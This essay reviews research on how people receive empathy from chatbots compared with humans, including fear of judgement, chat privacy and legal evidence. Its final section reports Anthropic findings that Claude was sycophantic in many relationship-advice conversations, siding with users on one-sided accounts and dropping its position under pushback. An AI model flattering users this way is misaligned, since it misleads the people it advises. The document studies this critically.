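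Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this study as a class project at Stanford, using a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 272 people in the final analysis rated the reply's empathy 9.2 out of 10 on average when it was labelled as human and 8.5 when it was labelled as AI. (These averages are from the statistical output; the text beside it has 8.9 and 8.0.) The effect was larger than in the original study, at d = 0.47, but that doesn't mean the penalty is growing, because with so few people the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.7.

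People who believed a human had written the reply also reported more comfort, validation and happiness, and less distress and annoyance, according to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*. People liked the AI-labelled replies, which averaged 8.5 out of 10, but liked the human-labelled ones more. The press release on that page therefore overstates the result when it claims that people "tend to reject" emotional support from a chatbot unless it carries a false human label.

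Rubin and colleagues found the penalty with short and long replies, with different delays, over several rounds of conversation and with more than one model. They also found that people who suspected, without being prompted, that their "human" partner had used AI rated the reply lower. The cause could run the other way, since someone who finds a reply cold may conclude that AI helped write it. Zhao found no clear effect of suspicion in the smaller sample.

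If suspicion does lower the ratings, it matters for the woman from the birthday dinner, because the chatbot offered to draft her apology. Her sister might find the message well put but still feel a little cheated if it didn't sound like the woman herself. Perry expressed a more general worry in a university release carried by Neuroscience News as *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*: "The more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow."

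### Understanding, shared feeling and care

The penalty for the AI label depends on what the reply offers. In one of the later studies, the researchers had the AI write three kinds of reply: some showed understanding ("it seems like you're very angry or sad"), some claimed to share the feeling, and some expressed care ("I'm here for you"). According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference to how people rated replies that showed understanding, but they rated the other two kinds higher when they thought a person had written them.

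The pattern did not appear in every study. In the first study, where each reply mixed all three kinds of empathy, the AI label lowered the ratings of all three by similar amounts. In Zhao's replication, which used the same mixed replies, the gap for understanding was small enough to be due to chance, but the gaps for shared feeling and care were not.

In a 2024 article on AI-driven therapy, Rubin and colleagues had predicted that people would probably not experience an AI's claims of shared feeling in the same way as a person's. This is likely because such claims are about the writer, so their truth depends on who the writer is. A stranger who will never write again can barely keep the promise "I'm here for you", and a chatbot can keep it only in the sense that the app remains available. So the human label in these studies comforted people partly by leading them to believe something false.

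### When the reply is for someone else

Readers with no stake in the reply seem to care much less about the label. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people rate advice to a friend facing a breakup, half of it written by GPT-4 and half by people. In the first of two experiments, 641 raters each saw five texts, all labelled as human, all labelled as AI, or all unlabelled.

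The AI label lowered the average quality rating of GPT-4's texts from 4.13 to 3.91 on a five-point scale, and that of the human texts from 3.64 to 3.52. The differences between labels were all in the expected direction, but none passed the researchers' strict test. The gap was no larger for care than for understanding. GPT-4's texts scored higher than the human ones for quality, understanding and care under every label.

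The design would tend to make the penalty for the AI label small. The researchers had picked the texts that earlier readers found most human, so raters may have found the AI label less believable. Each rater also saw only one label, so raters weren't prompted to compare the two. In the study by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, by contrast, outside raters saw labelled human and AI replies side by side, and the labels cut the AI's lead by more than half.

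Still, the contrast with Rubin and colleagues makes sense, because "I'm here for you" is not a promise to an onlooker.

### Waiting for a person

*The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of the paper by Rubin and colleagues, describes two studies in which people could get an AI reply immediately or wait for a human one. Some were willing to wait up to two years. Nautilus reports that this group made up 40% and that the other 60% took the chatbot's reply.

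The two-year figure probably reflects how strongly people felt about having a human respond, and is weak evidence of their patience. The length of the wait on offer apparently made no difference to their choices, but anyone who was really weighing up the delay would be keener to wait an hour than a year. Comfort about a quarrel is also of little use two years later.

In the second of these studies, the human would read the story but not write back. Some people still chose to wait because they wanted a person to know what had happened to them. The wording of a reply can hardly explain that choice, since there was no reply. Those who waited for a human expected better understanding, shared feeling and care, and hoped to feel less lonely. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious, though ScienceBlog's *People Prefer Human Empathy Over AI, Even When Identical* adds that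 some wanted to avoid being judged.

### Choosing a human and rating the AI higher

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) used true labels and let people choose whether a human or an AI would reply. In the first three of its four studies, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI", then read and rated a reply from that source. In the fourth study, people described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. The researchers then had replies written to two of these situations, one for which the person had chosen a human and one for which they had chosen the AI.

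| Study | Participants | Human writers | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults online | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 students | Selected online writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 adults online, own situations | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

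The ratings in the first row combine six questions about the reply, and the others measure how heard people felt. The AI's lead was much smaller in the third study, which used better human writers, so the size of the lead depends a good deal on which humans the AI is compared with.

The preference for humans was consistent but mild. A quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose the AI most of the time. Participants had up to twenty choices, and many may have tried both decks out of curiosity, which would pull the figure towards 50% and hide a stronger preference.

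The choices and ratings that Wenger and colleagues describe as a paradox measure different things. People chose a deck knowing only its source, but they rated a reply after reading it. They could therefore prefer a human source and still rate the AI's reply higher. The AI's advantage was less reliable when the questions were about the source. Its replies did not consistently score higher than those of the better human writers on how connected people felt to the responder or how authentic the reply seemed.

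People may also have rated the AI's replies generously because they expected too little of it. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found in a series of experiments that AI exceeded people's expectations of its empathy, and that this made its support seem more effective. But low expectations probably do not explain everything. If they did, people should have moved to the AI deck as the good replies came in, but they still picked humans more often over twenty choices.

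The ratings are also hard to compare because people rated only the replies they had chosen. Someone who picks the AI for a problem at work and a human for a bereavement is rating replies to two different kinds of problem. In the fourth study, about 20 of the 140 people who came back had chosen the same source all six times, so they could not be included in the comparison. *Do people want empathy from AI?*, the researchers' own summary, concludes that people "seem to emotionally benefit" from AI empathy despite avoiding it. That conclusion goes further than ratings made moments after reading a single message can support.

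### What a person's attention says

In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, Perry (2023) gave two reasons why the label should matter. The first is that people cannot feel that someone shares their pain once they know that a machine produced the words. The second is that human empathy takes time and emotional effort, which are limited. A person's attention is a sign that you matter to them because they could have given it to someone else, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing by replying.

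The second argument can be put in terms of probability. A kind reply is evidence that the listener cares to the extent that a caring listener is more likely to send it than an indifferent one:

strength of the evidence = P(kind reply | listener cares) / P(kind reply | listener does not care)

Suppose a friend who cared about the woman would answer her call at midnight half the time, and one who didn't would answer one time in twenty. The ratio is 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, so an answered call makes the odds that the friend cares ten times higher. A chatbot replies kindly to everyone who types, so the ratio for its reply is 1, and she learns nothing from it about whether she matters to anyone.

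In the lecture, Perry added that people learn whom they can trust later when a colleague or neighbour is unexpectedly kind. Desmond Ong, who worked with Perry on the labelling studies, similarly told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy between people builds a relationship they can call on when they next need help. This version of the argument rests on the help a friend may give later, such as a drive to hospital, so it does not depend on any view about machine consciousness.

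Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both", at least in medical care. They describe empathy as a way of paying attention. A nurse cannot decide to feel what a patient feels, but can decide to attend to the patient, and often begins to resonate with those feelings as a result. What the nurse feels then guides them towards what matters most in the patient's situation. They argue that an AI has no intention to help that could direct its attention, so it picks out the right thing only by accident.

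A chatbot trained to produce helpful replies reliably tends to pick out relevant details, whether or not it intends anything, so "by accident" seems too strong. Still, no one has chosen to attend to this patient. The researchers also cite evidence from medicine that patients reveal more when they sense that a doctor is emotionally attuned to them, and are more likely to follow treatment when they think the doctor is genuinely worried.

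Their moral objection is that simulated empathy misleads people, and that calling it empathy could lower what patients expect from human carers. They object less to a chatbot that works as a "smart journal" and helps people reflect on their feelings, provided nobody calls this empathy.

### The case for machine empathy

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) examines how an AI's words affect the person who receives them, leaving aside whether the AI can really empathise. The paper argues that if someone feels understood and less distressed, that relief is real whatever produced it. It also compares AI with people, who tire of empathising, avoid it with strangers, feel it more readily for members of their own group, and sometimes treat others unfairly for the sake of the person they feel for. When the researchers tried prompts based on classic psychology experiments,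 ChatGPT showed none of these failings. This informal test of one chatbot is weak evidence that AI empathy is unbiased, but the evidence of human failings is much stronger.

They concede that people may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them in particular, and that those who get used to tireless sympathy may come to find their friends disappointing. They also think it is dishonest to hide that a reply came from an AI.

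Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply to Perry. They argue that the value of empathy cannot depend only on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's empathy is worth something even if the child doubts it. This example seems to support Perry's position more than it weakens it. The parent's empathy has value despite the child's doubts because the parent really does care, and the dispute is about whether anything similar is true of a chatbot.

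Their other suggestion, which is harder to dismiss, is a personal AI that treats one user as more important than anyone else and whose empathy deepens as the relationship does. Users might well find its care authentic. But if it would become equally devoted to anyone who bought it, its devotion would not reflect anything about this particular user.

### How the arguments fare against the experiments

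Perry's argument about effort does not fully explain the results of the labelling studies. The supposed human was a stranger in an online study who had been assigned to reply, and would have replied to whoever came next. Such a reply is little evidence that the recipient matters to the person who wrote it, yet people still valued it more when it was labelled as human. Perry's first argument, about shared feeling, explains this better, because even a paid stranger can be saddened by someone's story.

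In all four studies by Wenger and colleagues, people thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones. Some may have answered as if the AI were a person, but it looks as though they judged effort from the text and took long, careful paragraphs as a sign of it. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 1.09 more points of feeling heard for human replies and 0.72 for AI replies. So people value effort, and value it more in a person, as Perry expected, but they did not see much of it in the average human reply.

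Inzlicht and colleagues are right that people get something from replies they know to be artificial. But if the recipient's experience is what counts, the source matters too, because the label changes that experience. The two sides disagree less about these facts than their papers' titles suggest. Inzlicht and Perry both helped write *AI-Generated Empathy*, which accepts that people rate AI-written replies higher, that the AI label lowers those ratings, and that people still tend to prefer human empathy. Ratings cannot settle whether a machine can empathise, which is Montemayor and colleagues' main question.

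### Whether familiarity shrinks the penalty

If the penalty for the AI label comes from unfamiliarity, it should fade as people get used to chatbots. Familiarity should make little difference if the penalty arises because a chatbot's attention takes no effort and is available to everyone, since getting used to chatbots does not make their attention scarcer.

The evidence so far is more about whether people like AI than about how much experience they have with it. In the study by Yin and colleagues, people who already thought well of Bing Chat showed almost no penalty for the AI label. Cheryl Wakslak, one of the researchers, said in USC Today that whether attitudes would improve with experience "remains to be seen". Festor and colleagues found that attitudes towards AI had only a modest influence on ratings. Inzlicht and colleagues cite research in which people became more open to an AI's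 advice after good experiences with it. But giving advice is different from giving comfort, and the label already matters least when a reply offers only understanding.

Regular users are poor evidence on this point, because people who dislike confiding in a machine tend not to become regular users. The general public has had time to adapt, yet Zhao still found a clear penalty in late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch. However, Zhao's participants had a median age of 46, older than those in the original study, and may have used chatbots less than younger people. In some later experiments, most people chose the AI, but a person can prefer an AI for other reasons and still value its sympathy less.

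A proper test would randomly assign people who rarely use chatbots either to confide in one for several weeks or to change nothing, and then give everyone the same reply, labelled as human or as AI. Familiarity could even increase the penalty for the AI label, if people learn to recognise the standard reply and realise that everyone else gets it too.

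## Choosing an AI to avoid being judged

Fear of judgement makes people hold things back, and it seems to be one of the main reasons they confide in AI. Shi and colleagues let people choose between an AI and a stranger as a listener. Most chose the AI, and those who did expected it to judge them much less than a stranger would. But people who then talked to a stranger found the stranger far less judgemental than they had expected.

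The woman from the birthday dinner did not want to wake a friend, but she may also have been afraid to let a friend know how she had behaved.

### What people expected from each listener

Shi and colleagues recruited 1,951 people for three studies between March 2025 and April 2026. Participants wrote a few sentences about a significant emotional experience, good or bad, from the past month. They rated what it would be like to discuss the experience with an AI chatbot and with another participant, scoring 14 statements such as "I will feel understood" from 1 to 7. They also chose which of the two they would rather talk to. In the first study, they made this choice before giving the ratings. The researchers reversed the order in the other two studies so that people could not adjust their ratings to justify a choice they had already made.

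About 76% of participants chose the AI in the first study, 70% in the second and 63% in the third. By contrast, most people in the studies by Wenger and colleagues chose a human, perhaps because they expected only a single reply, and a person has more opportunity to judge during a whole conversation. The human in the first three studies was also always a stranger. In a fourth study, which lasted a month and did not specify a stranger, far more people initially chose a human than an AI for personal matters.

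The two groups of choosers had very different expectations. The table shows the average gap between each group's ratings of the two listeners on the seven-point scale.

| Expected quality | All participants | People who chose the AI | People who chose the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not judging | AI ahead by 1.32 | AI ahead by 1.93 | No clear difference |
| Emotional support | Human ahead by 0.79 | Human ahead by 0.10 | Human ahead by 2.24 |
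| Good advice | No clear difference | AI ahead by 0.63 | Human ahead by 1.26 |
| Confidentiality | AI ahead by 0.39 | AI ahead by 1.04 | Human ahead by 0.97 |

People who chose the AI thought it would be almost as supportive as a person and much less judgemental (d = 1.17). If the differences between their two ratings are normally distributed, nearly nine in ten of them expected less judgement from the AI. People who chose the human expected far more support from a person than from the AI and no more judgement, so avoiding judgement gave them no reason to choose the AI.

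Shi and colleagues then tested how well each belief predicted the choice with the other three held constant. The more support people expected from the human relative to the AI, the more likely they were to choose the human, with an odds ratio of 3.25. The ratio was 2.25 for non-judgement, 1.40 for advice and 1.36 for confidentiality.

Each ratio seems to describe a difference of one standard deviation. If someone equally likely to choose either listener came to expect one standard deviation less judgement from the human, their odds of choosing the human would rise from 1 to 2.25, or a 69% chance. Expecting one standard deviation more support from the human would instead raise the chance to 76%. So fear of judgement matters a good deal, but expected support matters at least as much.

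These results don't show that the beliefs caused the choices. Someone who uses chatbots every day and likes them may rate them highly on everything and choose them out of habit. Asking for the ratings first does not rule this out.

### Who preferred the AI's support

In the second and third studies, participants then talked about their experience by text for five minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to an AI (GPT-4o in the second study, Claude Opus 4.6 in the third) or to another participant acting as listener. Human and AI listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. Participants knew who they were talking to, and many did not get the partner they had chosen. The main analysis covers 944 people who shared an experience.

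Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher than those who got a human, and were 1.22 points more satisfied with the conversation. People who had wanted a human but got the AI were about half a point more satisfied than people with human partners, but they did not find their partner significantly more empathetic or enjoy the conversation significantly more.

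The AI's messages do not appear to explain this. A language model that rated the conversations found the AI equally empathetic whether or not the person had chosen it. People who had chosen the AI apparently got more out of similar messages.

Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to whether people got the partner they had chosen. But if that were the reason, people who talked to a human should also have benefited from getting their choice, and it made no significant difference to them. A simpler explanation is that people who choose an AI already think well of AI. That would also fit the Bing Chat experiment, in which people who liked the chatbot showed almost no penalty for the AI label. Shi and colleagues randomised the partner but could not randomise the preference, so they cannot separate these explanations.

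### A stranger judges less than people expect

After the conversation, participants rated their partner on the same qualities as before. Those who had talked to a human rated that person 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected (d = 1.02). If the differences followed a bell curve, roughly 85% of this group would have found their partner less judgemental than expected.

However, participants did not find the human more supportive than expected. The average rating for support was 0.15 points below expectations, which could be chance, and among people who had chosen a human it was 0.69 points below. The AI exceeded expectations by 1.07 points for support and 0.52 points for non-judgement.

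Adding these changes to the original expectations gives a rough comparison of the two listeners after people have tried them. The AI's lead for not judging shrinks from 1.3 points to about 0.6. For emotional support, the human's lead of 0.8 points becomes a lead of about 0.4 for the AI. After trying them, people therefore had less reason to choose an AI to avoid being judged and more reason to choose it for emotional support.

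Participants also said whom they would choose the next time they had a significant emotional experience. Of those who had just talked to an AI, 70% chose an AI, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues stress that talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose one again, but the sizes of the groups suggest that talking to a human had a larger effect. About 68% of the people who talked to an AI had originally chosen one, so their overall preference barely changed. Among those who talked to a human, the share choosing an AI fell from 62% to 46%. Without a group that talked to nobody, it is hard to know how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

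The surprising result also calls for caution. The human listeners were told to be kind and would never meet the speaker again. The analysis left out conversations in which the partner dropped out or either side sent fewer than three messages, which probably removed some of the coldest listeners. Only one of the four statements in the non-judgement rating mentions judgement. The others cover whether people could be open about their emotions and true to themselves, and whether they worried about the impression they made. A listener may also type kind words while privately disapproving.

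### What someone who avoids judgement misses

A person who takes every embarrassing subject to a chatbot never finds out how other people would have reacted. They still expect people to be as harsh as before, so the chatbot continues to look like the only safe listener. Avoidance keeps social anxiety going in much the same way, because someone who skips every party never learns that most of the guests would have been friendly. In these studies, five minutes with a stranger corrected the expectation by more than a point out of seven.

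Acceptance also means more when the listener could have withheld it. If the woman told a friend what she had said to her sister, and the friend winced, laughed and invited her to lunch, she would learn that at least one person who knew what she had said still liked her, which she could not learn from the chatbot's reassurance.

But a friend is a riskier listener than an anonymous participant in a study. Friends remember, they may know the sister, and their opinion matters for years. Some fears of judgement are also accurate. A teenager whose parents have disparaged gay people has good reason to try coming out to a chatbot first. So the results with strangers do not show that people should confide in whoever is nearest.

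It matters a lot whether the chatbot is a step toward telling another person, as it was for the interviewee who used Pi to prepare for therapy sessions. The woman might similarly use the chatbot at midnight to work out what she is ashamed of, then tell a friend over lunch. If she feels better and tells nobody, she won't find out whether her friend would react as she expects.

### Experiments with a virtual interviewer

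The idea that people tell machines more because machines do not judge is much older than ChatGPT. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), tested it at the University of Southern California with an animated on-screen interviewer that asked people aloud about their sleep, their symptoms and what they were proud of. It nodded, smiled and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that".

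The researchers told some participants that software controlled the interviewer. They told the others that it was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing its responses. Regardless of what participants were told, a hidden operator controlled some of the interviews and software ran the rest. This let the researchers separate the effect of believing a person was in control from the effect of a person actually being in control.

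People who thought they were talking to software had less fear of being judged while disclosing things than those who thought a person was watching. They scored 16.5 on a scale of fear of negative evaluation, compared with 18.6, and also tried less hard to make a good impression. Whether a person was really in control made no detectable difference to either result.

The effect was modest. The paper reports a d of 0.75 for fear of negative evaluation, but its other statistics imply about 0.39. The difference in impression management barely reached statistical significance. The researchers also excluded more than a third of the 239 participants, most of them for answering incorrectly when asked who had controlled the interviewer. People who doubt what a researcher tells them may differ from people who don't, so the exclusions weaken the comparison.

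This paper measured how people felt about disclosing things, not how much they disclosed. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, people in a study by Lucas and colleagues, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, disclosed more, and more honestly, when they thought they were speaking only to a computer.

The human listener in the experiment was a stranger watching from another room, which is more unnerving than a friend across a table. One participant complained, "I don't even know these people." The experiment shows that people relax when they believe nobody is watching, but not that they would rather tell a machine than someone they trust.

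An older survey method that Gratch and colleagues describe helps explain why chatbots feel safe. An interviewer asks a question aloud, and the person writes down the answer and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will read the answer later, because they hold back largely for fear of being judged at that moment. A person typing to a chatbot is in a similar position, because the company may store the words but nobody is there to react to them.

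Gratch and colleagues also cite a 1996 review which found that people disclose more to computers than they do in traditional assessments, especially about things that are illegal, unethical or stigmatised. The review attributed this partly to "an illusion of privacy" and an impression that answers "disappear" into the computer.

### Experiments that found no difference, or the reverse

Later experiments do not consistently show that people tell machines more. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had people chat online about either their feelings or their plans for the day. They told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, though a person wrote all the replies. Ho writes in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that participants disclosed just as much to the supposed chatbot as to the supposed person. Talking about feelings also made them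 feel better and more understood, to the same degree whichever partner they thought they had.

This result does not refute the earlier one. The study had 98 participants, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, a paper about companion chatbots. A study of that size would have only about an even chance of detecting an effect about as large as the one in the interview experiment (d = 0.39). Still, the result counts against the idea that people are bound to be much more open with a machine.

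Folk, Yu and Dunn, in *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human. Their feelings afterwards depended on how supportive the partner was, but not on whether they thought it was human. A sizeable effect of that belief would probably have shown up in a sample this large. But people have little reason to fear judgement when they share good news.

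One experiment found the opposite effect. According to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, people revealed more to a chatbot when researchers introduced it as human, although many still suspected it was a bot. The effects were not large.

People may talk more to a partner who seems human because the conversation feels more sociable. But they may also hold back because such a partner seems more able to judge them, which matters mainly when they have something shameful to say. This would explain why the virtual interviewer, which asked about psychological symptoms, gave a different result from a chat about good news.

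*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short review of research on conversational programs, supports this explanation with a study in which people were more likely to disclose something shameful to a voice without a body than to an animated character or a human interviewer. Cox also notes that findings about human-like features conflict, and that people's existing beliefs about chatbots affect the results.

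Memory may have a similar drawback. In Cox's research, some users of a chatbot that forgot each session said they had not felt judged, and one compared it to writing a journal with helpful prompts. Precise recall of users' earlier statements raised privacy concerns. Yet most of the people Siddals interviewed wished their chatbot remembered them. A chatbot that remembers last year's birthday dinner could ask a much better question about this year's, but the woman might start to feel that it had formed an opinion of her.

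### Telling an AI what you cannot tell others

Shibuya (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, looked for the same motive in a 2025 survey of 2,400 generative AI users in Japan, aged 18 to 69, carried out by the advertising group Hakuhodo DY Holdings. The answers people could tick included that they had consulted AI about "matters that I cannot tell others" and that they need not worry about the AI's opinion of them, because it was not human.

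Shibuya also used two statements about whether the AI's thinking and logic resembled the user's own, on the theory that people trust a listener who follows their line of thought. Combining these statements with the answer about not worrying gave four groups:

| Group | People | Had told AI something they could not tell others | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither belief | 1,986 | 8.9% | 1 (comparison group) |
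| AI thinks like me | 262 | 16.8% | 2.08 |
| No need to worry what it thinks | 91 | 40.7% | 7.05 |
| Both beliefs | 61 | 52.5% | 11.35 |

People with both beliefs were about six times as likely to have told AI something they could not tell others (52.5% against 8.9%). Shibuya describes this as an "eleven-fold increase" in the likelihood of disclosure, but eleven is the ratio of the odds.

The differences are large, but the groups that matter most are small. Only 152 of the 2,400 people, about 6%, said they used AI because they did not have to worry about what it thought. Of the 289 people who had told AI something they could not tell others, only 69, about a quarter, ticked that reason. Some of the rest may have felt free from judgement without ticking the box, but others may have wanted an answer that nobody they knew could give.

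Shibuya warns that the survey cannot show what caused what. People inclined to confide in AI may afterwards come to see it as similar to themselves. Someone who has told a chatbot a secret without anything bad happening may also conclude that there is no need to worry about what it thinks. And people who use AI heavily, or who tick many boxes in any survey, would be more likely to tick both answers. Separating these possibilities would require an experiment that changed people's beliefs about the AI.

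Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs for health* that people were less inclined to use a chatbot for more sensitive health conditions. Their representative sample of 1,388 Dutch adults imagined using a chatbot after a visit to a doctor or psychologist, either to ask about a condition or to summarise a letter about it. Each participant considered two scenarios, one with a less sensitive condition, such as anaemia, and one with a more sensitive condition, such as an eating disorder. If fear of judgement were the main reason for using chatbots, people should have been keener to use them for the sensitive conditions.

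This conflicts less with the other findings than it seems. Beets and colleagues compared two topics discussed with the same chatbot, whereas Shi and colleagues compared two listeners for the same experience. A person may be reluctant to discuss an eating disorder with anyone and still find a chatbot easier to talk to than a colleague. In these scenarios, people had also already made the hardest disclosure, telling a professional about the condition. They then had only to weigh the chatbot's usefulness and its risks, including that it might leak private information.

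### Whether a chatbot keeps secrets

People disagree about whether AI is more confidential than a human stranger. In the studies by Shi and colleagues, those who chose the AI rated it about a point more confidential than the stranger, while those who chose the human rated the human about a point more confidential. But the researchers had told everyone that the conversation would be anonymous and confidential. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of what people expect from an ordinary chatbot account, and the promise may partly explain why confidentiality had so little influence on the choice.

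Whether it is safe to tell a chatbot a secret depends on who the user wants to keep it from. A friend is more likely than a chatbot to let it slip to people the user knows. But the chatbot's company has a written record of the conversation, which a friend on the phone would not have.

Employees or contractors may read some chatbot conversations. In 2025, Google told users in its Gemini privacy notice that human reviewers looked at some conversations, and asked them not to enter anything confidential. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detected a user planning to harm others, a small team would review the conversation and could refer an imminent threat to the police.

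In August 2026, the US edition of the Korean newspaper Herald Economy wrote that reports about chats involving stalking and planned killings had led to arrests. It called the reporting standards inconsistent, contrasting a murder plan in Florida that reached the authorities with a mass shooting in Canada where nobody had acted on the warning signs.

Therapists may also break confidentiality to prevent serious violence, so a chatbot company that does so is not unusual. But a therapist normally explains the limits of confidentiality before the client says anything important. The chatbot company's equivalent explanation is in its privacy policy, which someone who starts by asking for help with work emails and ends up confessing something has probably never read.

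Deleting a chat does not always remove it. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those deleted by users, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers wanted the records as evidence in a copyright case, and the order affected huge numbers of people uninvolved in the dispute. OpenAI's obligation to keep new conversations ended in September 2025.

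### Chats as evidence in court

Legal privilege lets a person keep certain conversations out of court, such as those with a lawyer and, in many places, a doctor or therapist. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned on a podcast that conversations with ChatGPT had no such protection, even though people told it the most personal things in their lives. Altman thought they should be protected, which would also have benefited OpenAI, as it was fighting a court order requiring it to keep users' chats.

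The warning still applied a year later, when TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) included emotional support among the uses that feel private but involve conversations others may be able to access. Police can seek chatbot records in criminal investigations, and companies or other opponents can seek them in civil cases, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026). Giannoni's *Private Thoughts, Public Evidence* (2026), written for an American law firm, also describes these records as an emerging source of evidence in civil lawsuits.

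American courts have disagreed about whether legal privilege covers what people write with chatbots to prepare a case. In February 2026, a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who was facing securities fraud charges, to hand over defence notes he had written with Claude (Arshad, 2026, *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court*). Gil (2026), in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, contrasts this with a Texas decision that privilege did cover someone's use of ChatGPT in a commercial dispute.

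Neither ruling offers much to someone who used a chatbot for comfort, because both concerned protections for legal preparation. Protecting emotional conversations would need a different legal basis, perhaps one modelled on the privilege for therapy. It would also require deciding whether a general chatbot counts as a therapist when the same conversation includes unrelated tasks, such as recipes or work emails.

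The risk that any one user's chatbot conversations will be used as evidence is small. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found at least 12 such cases in two years. The newspaper probably missed others, but even several hundred would be few compared with the millions of personal messages that people send ChatGPT every day.

A court can usually make a friend testify too, but the friend will remember only roughly what the woman said and may forget most of it within a year. A chat log preserves her exact words and when she typed them. Experts cited by Racovsky say such records reveal people's thoughts and intentions with unprecedented clarity. One bad evening is unlikely to matter to anyone, but in a later custody dispute, the other side's lawyer might want to use a year of midnight messages about losing her temper.

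## When not judging becomes agreeing

A listener can refuse to condemn someone without approving of what they did. Suppose the woman from the birthday dinner adds that her sister had been making digs at her all evening, and asks whether she was wrong to snap. A chatbot might say, "You stood up for yourself. Your sister sounds toxic, and you don't owe her an apology." Or it might say, "An evening of digs would wear most people down, and one sharp remark doesn't make you a bad person. It may still have hurt her, with everyone watching. What had she said just before?"

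Both replies are kind to her, but only the second fits Rogers's idea of positive regard. The first approves of the remark. It also judges, because it condemns the sister on the word of someone who is angry with her.

Sycophancy can also look like disagreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you". This contradicts what the user said but is probably what the user hoped to hear. They call this social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, outlook or self-image, whether or not the model agrees with the user's stated opinions.

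### How often Claude agreed too readily

Anthropic's 2025 study found that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, but could not show how often it should have. The company's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closer to an answer. Anthropic sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026, and filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or how to talk to a crush. Health made up 27% of these requests for guidance, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

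Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic focused on relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations. Its percentages imply that relationships accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations, but only an eighth of all guidance conversations.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the user wanted to hear. The judge could not determine who was right in a quarrel, and mostly did not need to. Telling a user that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them is sycophantic because one person's account can't support that much confidence, even if the claim is true.

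Anthropic checked only a small subset of the judgements by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. A Claude model judging a reply may also miss the same problems Claude missed when writing it. The exact rates are therefore less reliable than the broad finding that Claude did much worse on relationships than on most other topics.

### Why quarrels invite agreement

Anthropic's explanation starts with how often users disputed what Claude told them, which happened in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with this pushback and 9% of those without. Some of that difference may come from how sycophancy was measured, since Claude can only fail to keep to its position if someone has challenged it.

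Pushback also explains little of the gap in sycophancy between relationships and other topics. If pushback adds nine percentage points to the rate of sycophancy, six more conversations with pushback in every hundred would raise the rate by about half a point (0.06 × 9), but the rate for relationships was 16 points above the overall rate. Pushback may have a stronger effect in a conversation about a quarrel than in one about savings, but most of the gap probably has another cause.

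The most likely explanation, which Anthropic also mentions, is that Claude gets only one side of the story. The woman chooses what to include, and she can leave out something important without being dishonest. She remembers every dig, but may not have noticed her sister's face after the remark. A model that treats her account as true and reasons correctly from it will side with her even if it has no tendency to flatter. Training that rewards agreeable replies makes it more likely still to take her side.

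More detail doesn't help if it all comes from the same person. Anthropic lists large amounts of one-sided detail among the ways users got Claude to abandon its first assessment. Claude also helped some people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

Chatbots make this worse by asking few questions. If the chatbot asked the woman how the sister would describe the evening, it would still have only the woman's version, but she would at least have to think about the answer.

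### Retraining Claude on relationship advice

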